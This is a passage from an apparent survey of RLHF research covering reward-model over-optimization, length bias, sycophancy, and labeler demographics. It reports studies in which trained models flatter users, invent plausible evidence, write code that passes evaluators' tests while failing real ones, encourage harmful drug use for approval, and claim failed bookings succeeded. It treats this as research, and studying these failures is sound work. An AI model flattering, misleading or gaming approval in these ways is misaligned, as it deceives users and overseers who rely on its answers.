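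Reward models also learn to favor stock phrases. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers aren't asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a reference summary raised its score about 66% of the time with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and 26% of the time with the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the phrase is often appropriate. That may be why the over-optimized summaries ended with pleas for help.

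Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the choices of judge models, which are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version opened with the same line.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids overoptimization, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the results.

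Quality again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. Under weak constraints, the largest models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ was about as good. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever-larger one.

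The cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each with a starting probability of one third. In the data, A beat B once and B beat A once. The DPO loss depends only on how A's probability changes relative to B's, and is lowest when both change by the same factor. The loss is therefore just as low if A and B fall to 1% each and C, which no labeler has judged, rises to 98% as it is if all three probabilities stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference pair and saw all three methods move substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

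### Larger judges and more comparisons

Using a larger reward model still helped in a 2026 experiment by Raychev and colleagues. They followed the same plan as Gao and colleagues, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge fitted to readers' votes on Reddit stories. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a best gold rating of 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would rate the last policy's output above the first's about 79% of the time. These judges gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

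A judge's accuracy was a worse guide than its size to how good a policy it would train. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the policies trained on their choices had lower peak scores in seven of eight settings. A reasoning judge saved partway through its own training, when it was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. However, the gold judge also answers without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by similar judges. A different language model preferred stories from the policies trained by non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to an even split.

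For the number of comparisons, the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of $N$ at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold score. With $M$ comparisons, this peak followed

$$R_{\text{peak}} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

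The fit explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxies, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The same form held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. Under this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by about $1.02b$, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only $0.79b$. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. Part of the early gain may come from more varied prompts rather than from more comparisons.

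Fresh comparisons address a different weakness because they cover the kind of text the policy has learned to write. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under these assumptions, dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.8 to 3.0. They did not test this prediction, and it fails for large $k$ because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the predicted score grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

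Aouad and colleagues list ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, among the methods that can reduce over-optimization. An ensemble can cancel errors that differ from model to model, but if every model learned from the same comparisons to give longer responses higher scores, the ensemble will do so too.

### Correcting for length

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length shortcut from both PPO and the reward model. Their changes to PPO included a stronger KL penalty and a deduction for long answers. These mostly produced answers that were shorter than ordinary PPO's but still longer than the supervised model's. Some runs failed to raise the reward. None of the resulting policies won more than 49% of simulated comparisons with ordinary PPO.

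Changing the preference data had larger effects, both good and bad. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on the balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons.

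Length correction also doesn't stop over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, quality still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply than before. Developers still need such corrections, as the team behind the Beam model did in 2026, but after one shortcut is removed, the policy can still exploit others.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training when the gold score peaks avoids the decline, whatever its cause. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

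In the stories experiment, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training with judges that answered directly, and 130 with judges that reasoned first. A 130-point loss means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version about 68% of the time. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the highest of about 47 noisy ratings tends to be inflated by chance. The timing of the peak varied widely. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130, so a training schedule that suits one model can be far too long for another.

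Holding the policy too close to its starting point also hurts performance. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the DPO constraint in shorter runs, the weakest setting gave the best gold rating, 1,122, and the strongest gave less than 400.

Aouad and colleagues derive a rule for setting the limit in advance, under which the allowed KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the limit by only about 0.7. But they tested best-of-N sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, both of which choose among answers that the starting model wrote. PPO needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the 0.7 figure does not apply to it directly.

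In practice, developers have to measure where the peak is. They can't find it with the reward model that supplies the training signal, because that model's score keeps rising past the peak. Labelers can instead compare versions of the policy saved at different stages of training. This takes far fewer judgements than training a new reward model, but it works only if labelers can tell when the answers have become worse.

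## Experiments on human judges: rewarding answers that only look right

Labelers don't always notice when an answer has become worse. If they choose a wrong answer because it looks right, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give the wrong answer the higher score.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score it gets in training. Over-optimization makes the training score diverge from people's judgments, and a larger reward model or more comparisons can reduce that divergence. They don't help when the judgments are wrong, because more comparisons from the same people train the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more accurately. This problem may also be harder for developers to notice. Broken sentences were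 easy to see in summaries from models trained on ROUGE, but a developer who checks a few persuasive wrong answers may believe them, as the labelers did.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people find in it. They had language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

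| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers seem to have had the most errors, yet crowd workers found the fewest in them. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The samples were small (24.6% is probably about 14 answers), so the ranking of the true error rates is uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain.

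The crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers, which at the typical hourly pay implies less than three minutes for both. They may therefore have missed errors as much from lack of time as from a tendency to trust confident writing, although lack of time alone doesn't explain why they missed more errors in the confident answers.

Other crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways too.

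### Choosing between agreement and truth

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They took 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data.

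Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The analysis used GPT-4 to judge which answer was more truthful, so it could miss errors that GPT-4 missed.

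To test the conflict directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest included the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, they compared a reply that persuasively agreed with the user to one that corrected the user.

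The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false reply higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Because the corrections were so brief, this result partly reflects higher scores for detail. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

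Five crowd workers also judged each pair of a false reply and an explained correction, making 1,330 judgements in all. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who held the false belief, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. But their task was unusually hard, because they could not look anything up and each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to deceive people. The result is a better guide to how people would judge a very persuasive model than to how often ordinary answers fool them.

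The researchers also used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, it selected a false reply about 75% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because none of the replies was true. So when a true reply was available, the reward model still selected a false one roughly two-thirds of the time.

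### Sycophancy before and after RLHF

All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected the most and GPT-4 the least.

These assistants had all been trained on human feedback, but that doesn't prove the feedback caused the behaviour. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. During that training, it became more likely to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from a different model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their wrong answers less often.

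*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from five families at different stages of training. The pretrained models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these further-trained models dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This comparison is good evidence that training after pretraining produces the behaviour, but weaker evidence that human preferences in particular are responsible, because that training also includes imitating example answers. The study also found another kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

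Such results are hard to combine because studies measure sycophancy differently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it in the research they reviewed, and criticized the field for not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

A formal result helps explain how a small preference for agreement can grow. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analysed this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes their result, the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward among the starting model's answers. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. From the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of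 strength $\beta$, the initial rate of change as the penalty weakens is

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta=0} = \text{Cov}(s,r) = p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ are the average rewards of answers that do and do not endorse the user's view. Light training thus increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user, and all of them score 0.1 higher than the rest. That gap means labelers prefer the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of agreeing answers still doubles to about 40%.

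The average gap matters most in light training. With a weaker penalty, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, so a reward model that scores true answers higher on average can still promote a few very persuasive false ones. This may be one reason the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy in some tests and increased it in others.

### Time-limited judges before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned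 more money for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two learned rewards, one fitted to judgements of similar answers and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers intended this to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

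| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later mistakes were not simply on harder questions. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

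The evaluators' comments and the model's outputs help explain why. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical, while the later version supplied plausible statistics. In one programming example, the later program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. The later program's tangled structure also made the error hard to find by reading the code. The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF, spending an average of 558 seconds on the later programs and 540 on the earlier ones.

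When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from PPO.

### A failed replication

How much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF depends on whether its training setup was realistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, according to GPT-4o. The reward models had not seen the passages. The policy therefore often could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, but a more plausible argument could still earn a higher score.

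Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the rest of the new setup but cut the policy's passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so much of the improvement came from access to the passage.

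Wen and colleagues replied that they had set the limits deliberately because real judges often lack the time or information to check an answer properly. That is true of some judges, but the original paper had presented its training setup as standard practice and had not mentioned these limits.

The replication weakens the claim that standard RLHF usually makes models more misleading without making them more accurate. It covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it doesn't overturn the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make its remaining errors more convincing. In the programming experiment, the training program cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that experiment without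 those limits.

### When the user is the judge

Unlike paid labelers, who usually judge someone else's conversation with a model, users judge answers to their own questions, and the model may know a lot about them from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful. In another, they asked for help with a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

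The starting model almost always behaved well in these two settings. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use when this brought approval, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, but still gave the others appropriate advice.

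The RLHF objective helps explain why such a small group can be enough. Its ideal solution chooses the best distribution of answers separately for each prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, harmful answers to 2% of users do not reduce the reward from the other 98%. A smaller group mainly gives the training algorithm fewer examples to learn from.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the starting model after training,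 and showed none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users would, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after adding user feedback to its reward, which suggests that the concern is not purely hypothetical.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to an AI that takes their side. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with an AI about a conflict in their own lives.

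| Effect of the supportive AI compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People thus gave better ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologize or put things right. A reward based on those ratings would favour these supportive replies. The study measured what people said they would do, not what they did later.

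The comparison is also more extreme than the choice a developer faces. In the live conversations, the critical AI had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have disliked unfair condemnation more than they liked flattery, and some may have been in the right. A balanced AI might have received better ratings than either version. The imagined disputes avoid part of this problem because other people had already judged the person to be wrong.

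Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the verdict had gone against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A model answering at random would do so 50% of the time, so the comparison with human advice is better evidence of a bias towards the user.

### From approval to deception

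These experiments bear on an argument about the future of RLHF:

1. Training on human judgements makes a model more likely to write what people approve of.
2. People sometimes approve of wrong answers, especially when the answers are hard to check.
3. As models become more capable, they do more work that people find hard to check, and they get better at making wrong answers look right.
4. Human approval therefore becomes a less reliable guide to whether an answer is correct.

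As in Lang and colleagues' installation example, none of this requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

RLHF by design selects for answers that people approve of, and approval rose in all three of Wen and colleagues' settings. Other factors also shape the finished model. The KL penalty keeps it near its starting point, and developers can add rewards that don't depend on what people like.

There is also good evidence that people can approve of wrong answers. They missed errors in confident answers, were less reliable at preferring corrections to harder misconceptions, and approved wrong programs that passed their tests. But training on human feedback made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries more accurate, and InstructGPT's answers were somewhat more truthful than GPT-3's. The summaries were a favourable case because the labelers had the short source texts in front of them. The results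 suggest that human feedback can improve truthfulness when judges can check the answers, and is riskier when they can't.

The claim about more capable models has the least direct support. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that future AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, but it doesn't test this experimentally. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't show that it gets worse with size. Some evidence goes against the claim. GPT-4 was the hardest to sway of the five assistants Sharma and colleagues tested, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy did not over-optimize sooner than a smaller one. None of these studies tested steadily more capable models with the same judges on a task the judges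 found hard to check.

Greater ability also makes more answers correct, so approval can become less informative while the answers people receive improve. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are correct, $a_c$ the share of correct answers that people approve, and $a_w$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{q\,a_c}{q\,a_c + (1-q)\,a_w}$$

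Suppose people approve 70% of correct answers. If half the answers are correct and people approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being correct. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 52%. Suppose a better model is right 72% of the time, but people still approve 65% of its wrong answers. An approved answer is then correct 73% of the time. Users are better off, but approval barely helps them identify correct answers, since any answer from this model has a 72% chance of being correct. Approval is also a weak signal for training the model to prefer correct answers to convincing mistakes.

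### Helping the judges

The simplest response is to give people more time. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people could evidently do the task with enough time. Hosking and colleagues also found many more errors than their crowd workers did. But careful checking is expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct three-minute verdict on a reading question, several times the price of an ordinary preference comparison, and their evaluators still made many mistakes. They didn't vary the time limit, so their experiment doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

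AI can also help people find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a language model to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers so that the researchers had known errors to test for. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the model did alone and found a similar number of real bugs.

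In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the same collection of reading questions Wen and colleagues used. Human judges who couldn't read the passage reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote from the passage, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues' reward models had no such check, so an invented quotation could look as good as a real one. The result is encouraging for questions where debaters can quote evidence, but it doesn't show that debate works where they can't.

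Xing's model of limited attention gives a way to compare these methods by how well they help judges notice the differences that matter. A critique that points to a hidden bug helps, but one that lists harmless style problems may use up the time a judge needed to find the bug. Choosing which pairs of answers to show judges can't replace such help if they would still overlook the important difference.

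Developers can also change the reward model. Sharma and colleagues changed the Claude 2 reward model's prompt to ask for truthful answers. It then selected fewer sycophantic replies, without any new human judgements. It still did worse than a perfect judge, because asking for truthful answers doesn't help when the model can't distinguish true replies from false ones.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

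More recent work suggests that further training can reduce sycophancy when a test can measure it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

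The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained on and to audits in longer conversations, so the models had learned more than how to pass particular tests. But the approach needs a way to measure the failure. The manipulation Williams and colleagues found would be difficult to target because it appeared only with certain users and standard tests did not detect it.

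## Surveys and labeler studies: whose preferences are learned?

Careful, well-informed labelers can still disagree, because some choices between answers depend on what a person values. The reward then depends on whom the developers ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in the InstructGPT paper that their training fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not to human values in general.

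### The people behind InstructGPT

The researchers who instructed the labelers also shaped what the model learned, as did the customers who supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its employees, which biased the group towards the company's contacts.

The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The 19 who answered OpenAI's anonymous survey also described their backgrounds.

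| | Labelers who replied |
|---|---|
| Age | 74% under 35, 26% from 35 to 64, none 65 or over |
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other |
| Ethnicity (some gave more than one) | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% white, 16% Latinx, 11% Black, 5% East Asian |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, seven others at 5% each |
| Highest education | 53% undergraduate degree, 37% master's degree, 11% high school |

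So few people replied that 5% is one person. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize. It also favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on comparing answers. This probably narrowed the range of opinion on the texts people disagree about most.

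The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired without a screening test agreed 77.3%. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have raised agreement, though the two groups may have judged different outputs.

### What 72.6% agreement can mean

If a share $p$ of labelers prefers one answer in a pair, two labelers picked at random make the same choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% would result if labelers split about 84–16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The rate also doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from differences in values. Few of the reward model's training prompts were openly about values. Labelers marked 7.7% as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement.

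The distinction matters because the same reward is used for everyone. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer the secular reply and 40% always prefer the religious one. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the secular reply 0.41 higher. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ gives the secular one 98% of the time. At InstructGPT's 0.02, it would almost never give the religious reply.

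The reward model receives the prompt but no information about the reader, so on every prompt of this kind it favours the reply the majority wants over the one the other 40% want. More comparisons would only make the estimate of the 60% share more precise. Following the majority would be right if everyone wanted the secular reply and 40% of the choices were mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard reward modelling makes this assumption, treating conflicting choices as noise around a shared judgement.

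Reward models also seem to match human ratings less well when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the correlation between reward-model scores and average human ratings was 0.33 across all examples and close to zero in one subset of the most disputed ones. Part of that drop is expected, because average ratings on disputed examples probably cluster near the middle of the scale, leaving less variation to predict.

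### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls by the Pew Research Center. They read off the probability each model assigned to each answer and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of similarity is

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

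where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D$ is a distribution over answers and $N_q$ is the number of options. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, half a group picks the first and half the second, and the model always picks the first. Half the probability has to move one step, so the score for that question is $1 - 0.5/3$, or 0.83.

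The table compares davinci, a pretrained GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

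In this study, text-davinci-003's answers were less similar than davinci's to those of every political and income group, though the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners. People nevertheless often cite the study as evidence that RLHF moved models towards liberal, well-off Americans. One reason for the drop is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with over 99% probability, while Democrats are more divided. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

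The comparison can't establish that labelers caused the tilt, because OpenAI has not published the data behind these products or identified the labelers. The favoured groups resemble the InstructGPT labelers in education, and every model poorly matched Americans over 65, an age group missing from the labeler survey. But only about three of the labelers who gave a nationality were American, so the labelers as a group can hardly have just passed on their own US politics. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the tilt, since text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on selected examples without a reward model, also scored higher for liberals (0.767) than for the very conservative (0.734). A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, kept roughly the same pattern as the pretrained models.

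Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven open reward models to score answers to questions from the same polls, then converted the scores into probabilities. These models best matched Southerners with less formal education, nearly the opposite of the OpenAI result. So human feedback does not push every model in the same political direction.

Polls are also poorly suited to measuring whose preferences a model has learned. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that on most questions the models' answers depended on the order of the options and on their letters, with a bias towards "A". Santurkar and colleagues' results changed little when they shuffled the options, which is some reassurance, but choosing a letter is still very different from writing a reply to someone. People also don't necessarily want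 an assistant to repeat their opinions. Someone who opposes abortion may still want a neutral answer about it.

### Asking people to rate conversations

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied those wishes more directly. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and views, and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers often asked them to pick controversial ones, and rated replies from up to four models to their first message.

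Model rankings differed between groups of participants. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Preferences also varied among individuals who asked about the same subject, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

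Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels from a representative US sample, took the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. All-male panels tended to choose models that served everyone else less well. Panels of 100 white people chose models that were slightly better for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others, where chance would give 25%.

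PRISM participants all spoke English and were recruited through one platform, Prolific, and they were disproportionately white and Western. Newer collections are larger. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. This suggests that the youth of InstructGPT's labelers mattered more than their politics, at least for general chat. The researchers work for Prolific, which gains if developers pay for demographically balanced samples. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, so a reward model may learn little about those qualities from ordinary conversations.

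Preferences don't always differ between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that when 550 raters chose between actions in everyday scenarios, they favoured particular traits at similar rates across nationality, age and gender.

### Labelers can choose only from what they see

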